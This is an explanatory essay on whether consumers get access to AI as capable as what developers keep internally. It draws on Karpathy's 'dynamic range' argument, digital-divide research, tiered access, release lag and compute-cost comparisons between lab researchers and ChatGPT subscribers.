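# Equal consumer access to AI and the concentration of the most capable systems inside their developers

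## What does it mean to say that everyone can use the same AI?

More than a billion people use artificial intelligence (AI) through chat products, which are websites and apps that answer typed or spoken requests. OpenAI launched the best known, ChatGPT, in November 2022 and passed a billion active users less than four years later, CTV News reported. By late September 2026, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app grew from 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to more than a billion by August 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what's next* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, said the app gained 350 million users in the year to October, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two companies' totals can't be added to get a world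 figure because they cover different periods and probably include many of the same people.

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users. Yet for a time free users and rich users had much the same models. Access parity means that ordinary consumers can use AI about as capable as anyone else can use, including banks, armies and the companies that build the models. It therefore requires much more than letting everybody open an account.

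### From the training run to the chat window

A frontier model is among the most capable models in existence at a given time. The companies that train frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called developers, or labs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how a developer makes one. The developer first collects and cleans an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a neural network (a web of simple processing units) works through that data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, which are the strengths of the connections between units. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Building a leading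 system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

People rarely use a model directly. Bengio and colleagues distinguish models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes and abilities with a chat interface, web access and content filters. Two people using ChatGPT can therefore be talking to different models, and so can one person on a single account. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a much older and weaker model than its users assumed. When a user asked for its knowledge cutoff, it answered April 2024.

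A developer can sell access to a model through a chat product or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A shop's customer service bot, for example, often uses another company's model through an API. Some developers instead publish the weights, making the model an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. Developers also use their own models to write code, analyse data and run experiments. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can use that model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reserve the term for systems that only the developer's own organisation can use. The wider definition is more convenient because a company's staff and its customers often use versions of the same underlying model.

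A developer uses computing power, or compute, to train a model, and then again every time somebody makes a request. The compute a model uses to work on a request is called test-time compute. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they can write more of them. Much of the argument about parity depends on who pays for test-time compute.

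### The argument for parity

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has worked on pre-training at Anthropic since May 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported. Karpathy's *Power to the people* (April 2025) argued that AI had spread in an unusual order. New technologies tend to start with governments or armies, pass to corporations and reach individuals last. Karpathy's examples are electricity, cryptography, computers, flight, the internet and GPS. Such technologies are at first scarce, expensive and usable only by experts. Chatbots spread in the opposite order. By then ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users, cost little or nothing and answered in whatever language a person spoke, while corporations and governments were getting comparatively little out of it.

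Karpathy attributes that lag mostly to the models of 2025, which knew a passable amount about nearly everything but were reliable experts in almost nothing. A corporation already employs lawyers, engineers and analysts, so a passable substitute for all of them makes it only slightly better at work it could already do. An individual is an expert in one field at most, so the same tool lets them work with contracts, computer code and research papers for the first time. Organisations also have old software, security rules and legal duties that nobody can fit into a prompt. Bureaucratic inertia slows them further, and a single invented fact can get an employee fired.

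"Money can't buy better ChatGPT," Karpathy wrote in the essay. He said Bill Gates was talking to the same GPT-4o as everyone else.

In *The Philosophy of Andy Warhol* (1975), Warhol observed that the president, Liz Taylor and the bum on the corner all drink Coca-Cola, and that "no amount of money can get you a better coke". European aristocrats once ate different food from peasants, but Warhol thought that in America the richest consumers buy essentially the same things as the poorest. The comparison fits what Karpathy described in 2025, but AI differs from Coke in two ways that might cause trouble. An AI's answer can improve with a second hour of computation, whereas a Coke is finished when it leaves the factory and buying another doesn't improve it. The Coca-Cola Company also doesn't use a stronger Coke than the one it sells to invent next year's recipe, but AI developers do something close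 to that. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that the company's model Claude plays a "very active role" in designing its successor.

Parity also requires that developers keep nothing much better for themselves. In 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told *Fortune* that the models inside the labs were "not that far ahead from what the public has access to for free", as quoted by Willison. Murati thought this was a healthy way to introduce a technology, because people could get a feel for its abilities and risks and prepare for what was coming. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* inferred that no big leap was near, and the critic Gary Marcus took the remark as confirmation that progress had flattened out.

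Murati's statement is now dated, and it was weak evidence even in 2024. She gave no measurement, and OpenAI had only just begun to train its next frontier models, when one would expect the internal lead to be small. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. Murati has since left OpenAI to run another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* describes a newer worry that too few people make the consequential decisions in AI and that the structure of the industry does too little to check them.

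*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's plan of June 2026, still promises broad access to AI. It opposes what amounts to power concentration, where a few people or institutions can impose decisions that others cannot check or reverse. It calls for everyone to have as much AI as they need, and one of its three goals is to give every person on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's term for AI that is generally smarter than humans). Another goal is to build an automated AI researcher, with AI systems possibly doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's own research by March 2028.

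Those two goals are compatible, but Altman and Pachocki promise only that everyone will have *a* very capable AI, which is a weaker promise than giving everyone the AI that OpenAI's researchers have. An automated researcher serves its developer first. If it helps to build a more capable successor, which then does the same, the result is recursive self-improvement. Giving each of eight billion people a personal assistant would not by itself give any of them a part in that process.

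### What money can buy

Karpathy qualified the argument by saying that how the benefits of AI spread depends on its "dynamic range", meaning how much better AI becomes as more money goes into it. The best AI a billionaire can buy resembles the free version if the range is small, but if it is large, organisations turn their budgets into more intelligence and rich individuals split off from everyone else. He imagined one child with a tutor called "GPT-8-pro-max-high" and another with "GPT-6 mini".

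The economics of training help to explain why the range began small. A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model afterwards, so it has good reason to spread the cost over as many users as it can. Test-time compute must be paid for again with each request. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger training runs. This shift is bad for parity because users cannot share the cost of an answer that only one of them asked for, as they can share the cost of a training run.

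Karpathy names three things that widen the range. Developers can train larger models on more data, and because larger models usually cost more to run, developers have a reason to reserve them for people who pay. They can let a model work longer on each request. They can also run many attempts in parallel and combine the results, which engineers call an ensemble.

Suppose a single attempt at a problem succeeds one time in ten, attempts are independent, and wrong answers are easy to spot. Twenty attempts then have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one success. A customer who can afford twenty attempts has in effect a far better AI than a customer who can afford one, even though both use the same weights. If nobody can check the answers, most of that advantage disappears, because the customer can't tell which answers are right.

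By April 2026, Karpathy was describing a similar split. A post preserved on Thread Reader contrasts people who had tried the free ChatGPT some time in the previous year with people who used the newest paid coding agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, for their professional work. Karpathy mentions a price of $200 a month. The first group laughed at the chatbot's mistakes, while the second watched agents finish programming jobs that would normally take days or weeks. According to Karpathy, the gains came in fields such as programming and mathematics because automatic tests can check the output, which makes training easier, and because business customers pay the most there. Search, writing and everyday advice had improved much less, even for people who paid.

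The dynamic range therefore depends on the task. Warhol's remark may still be about right for a letter to a landlord, but it no longer is for software. The post also weakens part of the 2025 essay, because a model that does days of skilled engineering is hardly "shallow" in that field, and a corporation can afford to run many copies of it.

Karpathy sets distillation against the forces that widen the gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reportedly spent about $10,000 to fine-tune its V3 model on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, and other researchers have distilled models with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can make weaker models more capable, but it cannot advance the frontier because it needs a stronger teacher,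 and the teacher's owner has its abilities before anyone else has the copy.

On a single day in September 2026, OpenAI announced some products that made access to its AI less equal and one that made it more equal. The Chinese technology writer 赛博禅心 (2026) reported in *OpenAI年度发布会实录* that the company introduced a $500 plan with 25 times the usage of its Plus subscription, and a fast lane for its GPT-6 Astra model that is up to eight times quicker at six times the price. The company also introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which comes close to Astra's ability at a fifth of the price.

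### Four gaps behind one app

People who use the same app may still differ in how much computing power they can use, which models they can use and when they get them. They may also all lack access to the systems the developer keeps internal. Karpathy's dynamic range applies most directly to computing power. The other gaps depend on decisions about permission, timing and secrecy as well as on price.

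OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) reports that the typical power user of ChatGPT consumes seven times as much compute as the typical user, and the company argues that every individual, business and country needs its own "slice of compute." The sevenfold figure measures actual use, which varies partly because some people are keener than others. How much people are allowed to use depends on prices and usage limits, which a developer can change overnight without changing the model or its release date.

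AI developers use tiered access, giving different groups of users different models, limits or safeguards. Some tiers depend on price. For example, on launch day OpenAI opened Dots, its always-on personal agents, to its Pro and Business Premium plans. Other tiers depend on trust. In a trusted access programme, a developer gives vetted organisations a model, or abilities of a model, that it withholds from the public, as happened with some of the strongest models of 2026. The gap between these organisations and the public can grow even while compute gets cheaper for everybody, because ordinary customers cannot buy their way into the programme.

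Access can also differ in timing. Release lag is the time between a model's first wide use inside its developer and its release to outsiders. The Decoder noted in 2024 that fine-tuning and safety testing often took several months. The lag can lengthen or shrink even if every customer gets the same model on the same terms, and a lag of the same length leaves outsiders further behind when progress speeds up.

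The systems that developers keep inside the company are the hardest to see. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a developer uses itself and the best model the public can use. Evaluators mainly measure it with a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, or a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Neither measures what a model is allowed to do. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that can read a company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Customers get filters, usage restrictions and a metered connection. A developer could therefore release every model on the day its own staff began to use it, at a price anyone could afford, and still keep the more powerful tool for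 itself.

A developer might also not release the model at all. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and think some may never be released. They reason from commercial incentives, chiefly the value of automating AI research before a competitor does, and acknowledge that outsiders know little about internal use. Users, academic researchers, journalists and rival companies all produce evidence about a model that is on sale, but when a model is only used internally, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to disclose.

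## What does research on digital divides say about equal access?

Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*. It holds that when the mass media put more information into a society, people of higher social status tend to absorb it faster than people of lower status. The gap in knowledge between them therefore grows, even though nobody ends up knowing less. The researchers used education to measure status. They limited the hypothesis mainly to science and public affairs news, and did not expect it to hold for subjects like sport or gardening.

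"Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge" (1970) gives five reasons why educated people learn more from the media than less educated people. They read more easily, already know more about the subject, and have more acquaintances to discuss it with. They are also more likely to seek out information and remember it. Finally, most science news in 1970 appeared in print, where editors wrote for educated readers and dropped a subject once it stopped being new. A chatbot weakens some of these causes because it can rewrite a tenancy law in plain words, in the user's own language, as many times as the user likes. Prior knowledge still matters, because a tenant who has never heard of a deposit protection scheme won't ask about one, and may not notice if the chatbot's answer is wrong.

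The original evidence was suggestive but fairly thin. Pollsters asked Americans four times between 1949 and 1965 whether they expected people to reach the moon. The share who said yes rose from under 20% to over 80% among the college-educated, while it reached 38% among those with only a grade-school education. But nobody measured how much news the respondents had seen, and the college-educated group was younger by the last poll.

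Tichenor and colleagues also reanalysed a 1959 study of a newspaper strike. Merrill Samuelson had given an 11-question current-events test to people in a town whose newspapers had been on strike for a week and in a nearby town that still had a newspaper. College-educated people outscored high-school-educated people by 1.08 questions in the town with a newspaper (96 people) and by 0.44 in the town without one (295 people). Losing the newspapers may therefore have narrowed the gap. However, Samuelson had no scores from before the strike, and the town that kept its newspaper was also better off.

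Tichenor and colleagues drew a sample of 600 people in Minneapolis and St Paul for a field experiment. Interviewers gave each person two science news articles and asked what they recalled, and the scientists quoted in the articles judged the accuracy of the answers. In all four comparisons, education correlated more strongly with understanding when the subject had often been on the front page. The largest difference was for social science articles that people read second, where the correlation was 0.28 for well-publicised subjects and 0.12 for the others. Education therefore explained about 8% of the variation in understanding for the well-publicised subjects and just over 1% for the others. None of the four differences is statistically significant on a standard test.

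Knowledge gaps can close. Tichenor and colleagues had little doubt that the moon landing of July 1969 convinced nearly everyone that people could reach the moon. They thought this was an exception, because the media usually lose interest in a topic before less educated people catch up, and new scientific findings replace old ones. AI models go out of date in much the same way. The people Karpathy described laughing at the free chatbot had accurate knowledge of a product that OpenAI had since replaced.

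### From access to skills to benefits

In the 1990s, concern about unequal access shifted to the internet, and researchers counted who was online and who wasn't. DiMaggio and Hargittai (2001), in *From the 'Digital Divide' to 'Digital Inequality'*, argued that this count would matter less as more people got online, and that researchers should also study inequality among people who already had access. They listed five ways these people differ: their equipment, freedom to use it as they like, skill, the help they can get from others, and what they use the technology for.

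The list fits AI well. One person has a phone and a free account, while another has a work laptop with a coding agent that can open files and run programs. One employer pays for the newest model, and another bans chatbots. A new user may sit next to a colleague who can show them how to check an agent's work, or may have nobody to ask. All of these people would answer "yes" if a survey asked whether they had used AI.

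In his overview *Digital Divide*, the Dutch sociologist Jan van Dijk credits Eszter Hargittai with coining the term "second-level divide" in 2002 for differences in skill among people who are already online. Van Dijk calls this the "deepening divide" because, in his view, digital inequality really starts when people begin to use the technology in daily life. Hargittai later studied first-year college students, who were similar in age and schooling, and found that their parents' education still correlated with their web skills and how they used the web, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Communications scholar and Northwestern University professor Eszter Hargittai*.

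*The Third-Level Digital Divide*, by Alexander van Deursen and Ellen Helsper, added a third level in 2015. They asked who gets something out of being online, such as a job, a cheaper purchase or a partner. In their survey in the Netherlands, people with higher social status achieved more through the internet even where they didn't use it more. According to a summary by the LSE (2016), carers and disabled, retired and unemployed people gained least, and people in cities gained more than those in the countryside. Helsper concluded that the internet might be making existing inequalities worse. A single survey can't establish that, because people with money and connections would probably have found jobs and bargains more easily even without the internet.

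There are three divides to look for in AI: who can use it at all, how well people use it and for what, and what they gain from it.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes the most regular international figures on AI adoption. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or other content) during a given period. According to *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), the estimates start from telemetry, the usage records that Microsoft's software sends to the company. Microsoft then adjusts them for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems.

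The figures for the second half of 2025 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Those for the second quarter of 2026 come from a September report, as summarised in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The "Global North" roughly means the richer countries. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Difference (percentage points) | North ÷ South |
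|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between North and South has barely changed. In the latest quarter, use grew slightly faster in the South relative to its starting level (about 5.2%, against 4.7% in the North). The ratio is the better measure of whether poorer countries are catching up, though the gap in points better reflects how many people are missing out now.

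Most causes of the divide in AI use are older than AI. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) lists unequal access to the internet, basic digital skills and electricity. Nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, according to Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025). Equal access to a good free model means little to someone without reliable electricity. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak data, management and institutions. It advises developing countries to adapt cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs instead of building frontier models. That may well be good value for a clinic or a farm, but a country that follows the advice will still depend on others for frontier models.

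Microsoft's percentages are hard to reconcile with the user totals that AI companies publish. There are about 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64, so 18.8% is about a billion. OpenAI alone had more weekly users than that by late September. Some of the difference probably comes from growth over the summer, people with more than one account, and users over 64. Microsoft might also be missing people who use AI only on a phone, because its data on phones is less direct than its data on Windows computers. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) states that "no single metric is perfect". The measure also counts someone who asked one question in three months the same as someone who runs agents all day.

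### How people use the same product

Only the companies that run chat products can see in detail what people do with them. Economists from OpenAI and several universities published the largest study of this kind, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), through the National Bureau of Economic Research. Software sorted more than a million messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher had to read them. Work accounted for 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree, 46% from those with one and 48% from those with some graduate education. People with the same app used it for different purposes, and those purposes varied with education, roughly as DiMaggio and Hargittai would have predicted.

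The same team found that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. This is consistent with Microsoft's findings, because a country where use rises from 2% to 4% has doubled its use but still falls further behind one where it rises from 30% to 35%.

The study covers only personal ChatGPT accounts, so it leaves out work done through company subscriptions and anything people do with a rival's model. Office workers are the most likely to have a company account, so the true difference in work use between more and less educated people could be larger than 11 points. Anthropic's Economic Index maps use of Claude across US states and hundreds of occupations, and distinguishes people who work with Claude from people who hand it whole tasks. Claude is one product among several, so its users may not resemble AI users in general.

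Companies' figures on benefits are weaker evidence still. A June 2026 Anthropic report found that 93% of Claude conversations produced something useful, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026). But people for whom Claude doesn't work tend to stop using it, so they drop out of the data.

Company data, such as OpenAI's figures on its power users, also show that some people use AI far more than others. But they rarely show whether heavy users have more skill, more money or simply more work that suits a chatbot. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. Training, for example, helps people who lack skill but not those who have hit a usage limit.

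For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and staff at Anthropic, an AI developer, how much time AI saves on tasks it is well suited to. Among the adults who use AI at work, 26% said such a task takes a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Most of the staff also thought AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, an expectation shared by only one in twenty US workers.

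The difference between 26% and 59% in the first comparison suggests a digital divide between the people who make AI and the people who only use it at work, but it does not measure what Anthropic withholds from its customers. Anthropic's staff may have better models and higher limits, but the survey does not separate this from other explanations. Many of them are programmers, and programming is where AI has improved most. They have colleagues who know the tools well and an employer that has built its working methods around them. They may also be more inclined than other people to think well of their own product.

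*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and independence and less on technical knowledge. Skilled use at Anthropic means supervising more work than anyone could read, whereas in Hargittai's time it meant finding the right web page quickly. Few people outside such companies have had a chance to practise this kind of supervision.

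### When AI helps the less skilled most

The strongest evidence against a widening gap comes from studies of people doing the same job with and without AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,179 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Because the rollout was gradual, they could compare agents who had the assistant with agents who didn't yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced barely improved. The assistant was trained on the best agents' conversations, and beginners seem to have picked up some of their methods from it.

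Noy and Zhang (2023) got a similar result in a randomised experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and offered half of them ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster, graders rated their work 18% better, and the gap between weaker and stronger writers narrowed. Both results contradict the knowledge gap hypothesis, which predicts that the most skilled people gain the most. They also support Karpathy's argument that a passable expert in everything is more useful to non-experts.

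In Kenya, AI advice instead widened the gap between stronger and weaker businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues offered small-business owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. On average, the mentor made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by 15% or more, while struggling owners did at least 8% worse than similar owners without the mentor. The struggling owners seem to have asked for help with harder problems. Everyone in the treatment group had the same model at the same price, which makes this a clear example of the third-level divide.

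The difference probably lies in who chooses the task and who can tell a good answer from a bad one. A support agent gets a narrow question and a suggested reply, and soon hears from the customer if it fails. A shop owner has to decide what to ask, which advice to follow and how to carry it out with little money, and may not find out for months whether it worked. AI narrows differences between people when it supplies the skill a job requires, but it can widen them when using it well takes skill.

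All three studies tested models from 2023 or before, which mostly answered questions. An agent that carries out a whole programming job requires less skill from its user at each step, which should help beginners. But it is also more useful to people who can describe a large project precisely and notice when it has gone wrong. According to Wilmers and colleagues, junior positions have made up a shrinking share of technical hiring at Anthropic. Beginners who aren't hired have limited use for a tool that would make them 34% better at a job.

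### The people who never appear in the sample

All of this research compares users with other users, or with people who could become users, so a frontier model that no outsider can use doesn't affect its results. Suppose a developer trained a system that did a year of research in a week and kept it for itself. Microsoft's adoption figures would not change, because the developer's few thousand employees were already counted as AI users. A survey of skills or benefits would be very unlikely to include any of them. If the free chatbot improved a little in the same year, researchers might report that the divide had narrowed.

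Microsoft's country rankings are a reasonable guide to how many people have taken up chatbots, but they show almost nothing about who controls the most capable systems. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, and 64.3% did in Singapore, according to อินโฟเควสท์'s *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026). The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, came 21st with 33.0%.

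In *A theory of the digital divide*, van Dijk (2013) complains that most studies describe individuals by age, income and education and list who has more access or skill. He argues for a relational view, in which inequality arises from people's positions relative to one another. An employer who decides which AI tools the staff may use has a kind of power over them that measuring each person's access separately wouldn't reveal. A developer has similar power over its customers, since it sets their limits and can withdraw a model they depend on.

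*The Big Data Divide* (Andrejevic, 2014) is probably the closest the field has come to describing such a relation. It discusses the companies that collect, store and mine personal data, and the people the data describe. The essay starts from an appeal by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, for people to have access to the data that their phones and social networks gather about them. Andrejevic agrees that they should, but argues that access wouldn't make them equal.

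A person with only their own reading history can learn what they have liked before, but a news company with everyone's histories can also recommend what similar people went on to enjoy. The company's advantage comes from combining the data, so giving each person their own share back doesn't remove it. Andrejevic argues that even if individuals received everyone else's data too, they wouldn't have the storage or processing power to use it. The writer David Weinberger had said that in the age of big data the smartest person in the room is the room. Andrejevic replies that "much depends on who owns and operates the room".

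Andrejevic also argues that people can't give informed consent to predictive data mining, because companies don't know in advance what it will find. It turns up patterns that nobody expected and often nobody can explain, and companies use them to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or health cover. In Andrejevic's survey in Australia, 95% of respondents supported a law that would let people opt out of online tracking, yet people keep using the services that track them. Andrejevic's explanation is that they dislike the arrangement but feel powerless to change it, whereas some commentators concluded that they don't really care.

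Later writers apply the idea to research. Metzler (2016), in *The Big Data rich and the Big Data poor*, warns that when companies hold the data and the skills to analyse them, outside scholars cannot repeat the companies' studies. Balazka and Rodighiero (2020), in *Big Data and the Little Big Bang*, distinguish nominal access from actual access. A dataset can be formally open to everyone but usable only by the few who can process it.

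Much of this applies to AI. A ChatGPT user can see their own conversations, while OpenAI can study those of over a billion people. The study of ChatGPT messages required OpenAI's cooperation, and nobody can check it without OpenAI's permission. A model that anyone may download but few can afford to run shows the difference between nominal and actual access. And people outside a developer can't prepare for how a system might be used if they don't know what it can do.

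Other parts of Andrejevic's essay don't fit AI. The companies he describes never rented their data-mining systems to the public. AI developers do sell access to models that are at or near their best, and a customer can use one against the company that sold it, for instance to draft a complaint or look for flaws in its software. Lack of expertise made the data divide hard to cross, and a chatbot supplies some of that expertise. Distillation can also pass on some of a strong model's ability, whereas a company's recommendations reveal very little of the database behind them. The AI gap might therefore close in a way that the data gap couldn't, at least as long as developers keep releasing what they build.

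Andrejevic also treats ownership as all or nothing, with no way to measure the distance between the two sides. That distance matters a great deal with AI, because a developer whose own model is three months ahead of the public's is in a very different position from one whose model is three years ahead. Processing power is the easiest part of the distance to measure, and it was also the last obstacle in Andrejevic's thought experiment. Somebody who received a free, unrestricted copy of a frontier model would still need the chips to run it.

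## How much more computing power can a developer use than a customer?

Someone with a free copy of a frontier model would still need chips every time they asked it something. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips carry out roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses. The bill therefore grows with the length of the text, which is why developers charge businesses by the token.

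### How more computing power makes a better answer

The simplest way to use more computing power is to let the model write more before it answers. A reasoning model looking for a bug might write down what the program should do, trace what it does, propose a cause, and try another if the first doesn't fit. All of this stays in the text the model is working from, so a result from line 40 is still available on line 400.

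ChatGPT's paying users can choose how much the model reasons by setting an effort level, such as Medium or Extra High. According to OpenAI, a higher level doesn't change the price per token, but it can increase the number of tokens and so the total cost. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI cost $40 per million output tokens. At that price, a 500-token reply costs two cents, or about two dollars if the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning.

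Running many attempts in parallel helps most with very hard problems. If an attempt succeeds one time in a thousand, 20 attempts give about a 2% chance of solving the problem, and 1,000 give about a 63% chance. If an attempt succeeds nine times in ten, two already give a 99% chance, so a richer user gains almost nothing by paying for more.

When nobody can check a model's answers, the user can still ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. If the model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, so paying for more attempts makes the answer worse. In practice, voting helps less than this because attempts by the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes.

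Teams of agents use even more computing power. One agent splits a job into parts, and others, often copies of the same model, work on the parts at the same time. In a software project, they might search the existing code, write the new feature, write tests and look for mistakes in each other's work. Each agent uses its own tokens to read files, run tools and report back. A team can take on jobs that involve more text than a single model can process at once.

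Each further gain in performance usually takes more computing power than the last. In December 2024, François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, published results for an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 75.7%. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much computing power, it solved 87.5%, a gain of about five percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only two results, and o3 is now an old model.

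Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to what extra spending achieves in research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks agents might find good solutions to many textbook problems in AI research but be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms that frontier developers use.

### What a subscription buys

In June 2026 every ChatGPT plan included GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's main model, and the plans differed mostly in how much customers could use it. Free users had limited use every five hours. Subscribers to the two cheapest paid plans, Go and Plus, could send 160 messages every three hours, after which OpenAI switched them to a "mini" version. Only the more expensive plans included GPT-5.5 Pro.

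By the autumn OpenAI was also giving different users access to different models. The prices in the table are those OpenAI announced with the Go plan, and the model details come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

| Plan | Price per month | Model for text chat | Effort | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Instant, or "Think" for harder questions | No fixed cap on everyday text chat; separate caps on files, images, voice and data analysis |
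| Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | As for Free | No fixed cap on everyday text chat; three hours of voice a day |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | Instant and longer thinking | Three hours of voice a day |
| Pro | $200 | GPT-6 Sol, plus GPT-6 Astra through "GPT-6 Pro" | Up to Pro, for difficult and long-running work | Weekly cap on GPT-6 Pro messages; no cap on voice |

A free user who chooses "Think" gets longer reasoning, but still from Luna, a less capable model. Karpathy's remark that Bill Gates used the same GPT-4o as everyone else therefore no longer describes ChatGPT. However, free users can now chat as much as they like, which they couldn't in June.

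Pro also comes in $100 and $500 versions. All Pro plans include an allowance for Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT where agents carry out longer jobs. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, the company emailed subscribers on 29 September to announce a cut to the $200 plan's allowance, but later cancelled the cut. For a while, some subscribers on the $200 plan got half the allowance that others did. OpenAI then doubled the lower allowance to match.

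The model can change in the middle of a conversation. ChatGPT's voice mode, which ran on a much older model when Willison complained about it in April, now uses its own GPT-Live models for conversation. Since 9 September it can pass harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, if the user's plan allows. OpenAI gives Go subscribers a mini version of the voice model, so Go and Pro users of voice mode may be talking to different models.

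### One researcher and one subscriber

In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company valued this use at list prices, which are what an outside business would pay for the same tokens. Over 21 working days, that comes to $50,400, or 252 times the price of a $200 monthly plan and 2,520 times the price of a $20 one.

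However, a subscriber can get far more than $200 worth of tokens. Parekh cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that somebody who uses a $200 plan to its limit gets about $2,500 of tokens a month at list prices. That averages about $83 a day. The researcher's $2,400 for a working day is about 29 times as much. Over a whole month the ratio falls to about 20, because the subscriber's total includes weekends and the researcher's does not.

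The ratio of 252 compares the list price of the researcher's usage with a $200 budget. The ratio of 20 compares the amount of computing work the researcher's AI can do with the amount the subscriber's can do. The two differ by a factor of 12.5 because the plan discounts list prices by that much. A subscriber can't keep buying at that discount, because usage beyond the allowance requires buying credits, where OpenAI offers them.

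Neither ratio measures what the researcher costs OpenAI, which doesn't pay its own list prices. Both are also based on a subscriber who uses the whole plan. By Parekh's figures, a typical subscriber uses about a fifth of the maximum, so the researcher would use about 100 times as much as a typical subscriber.

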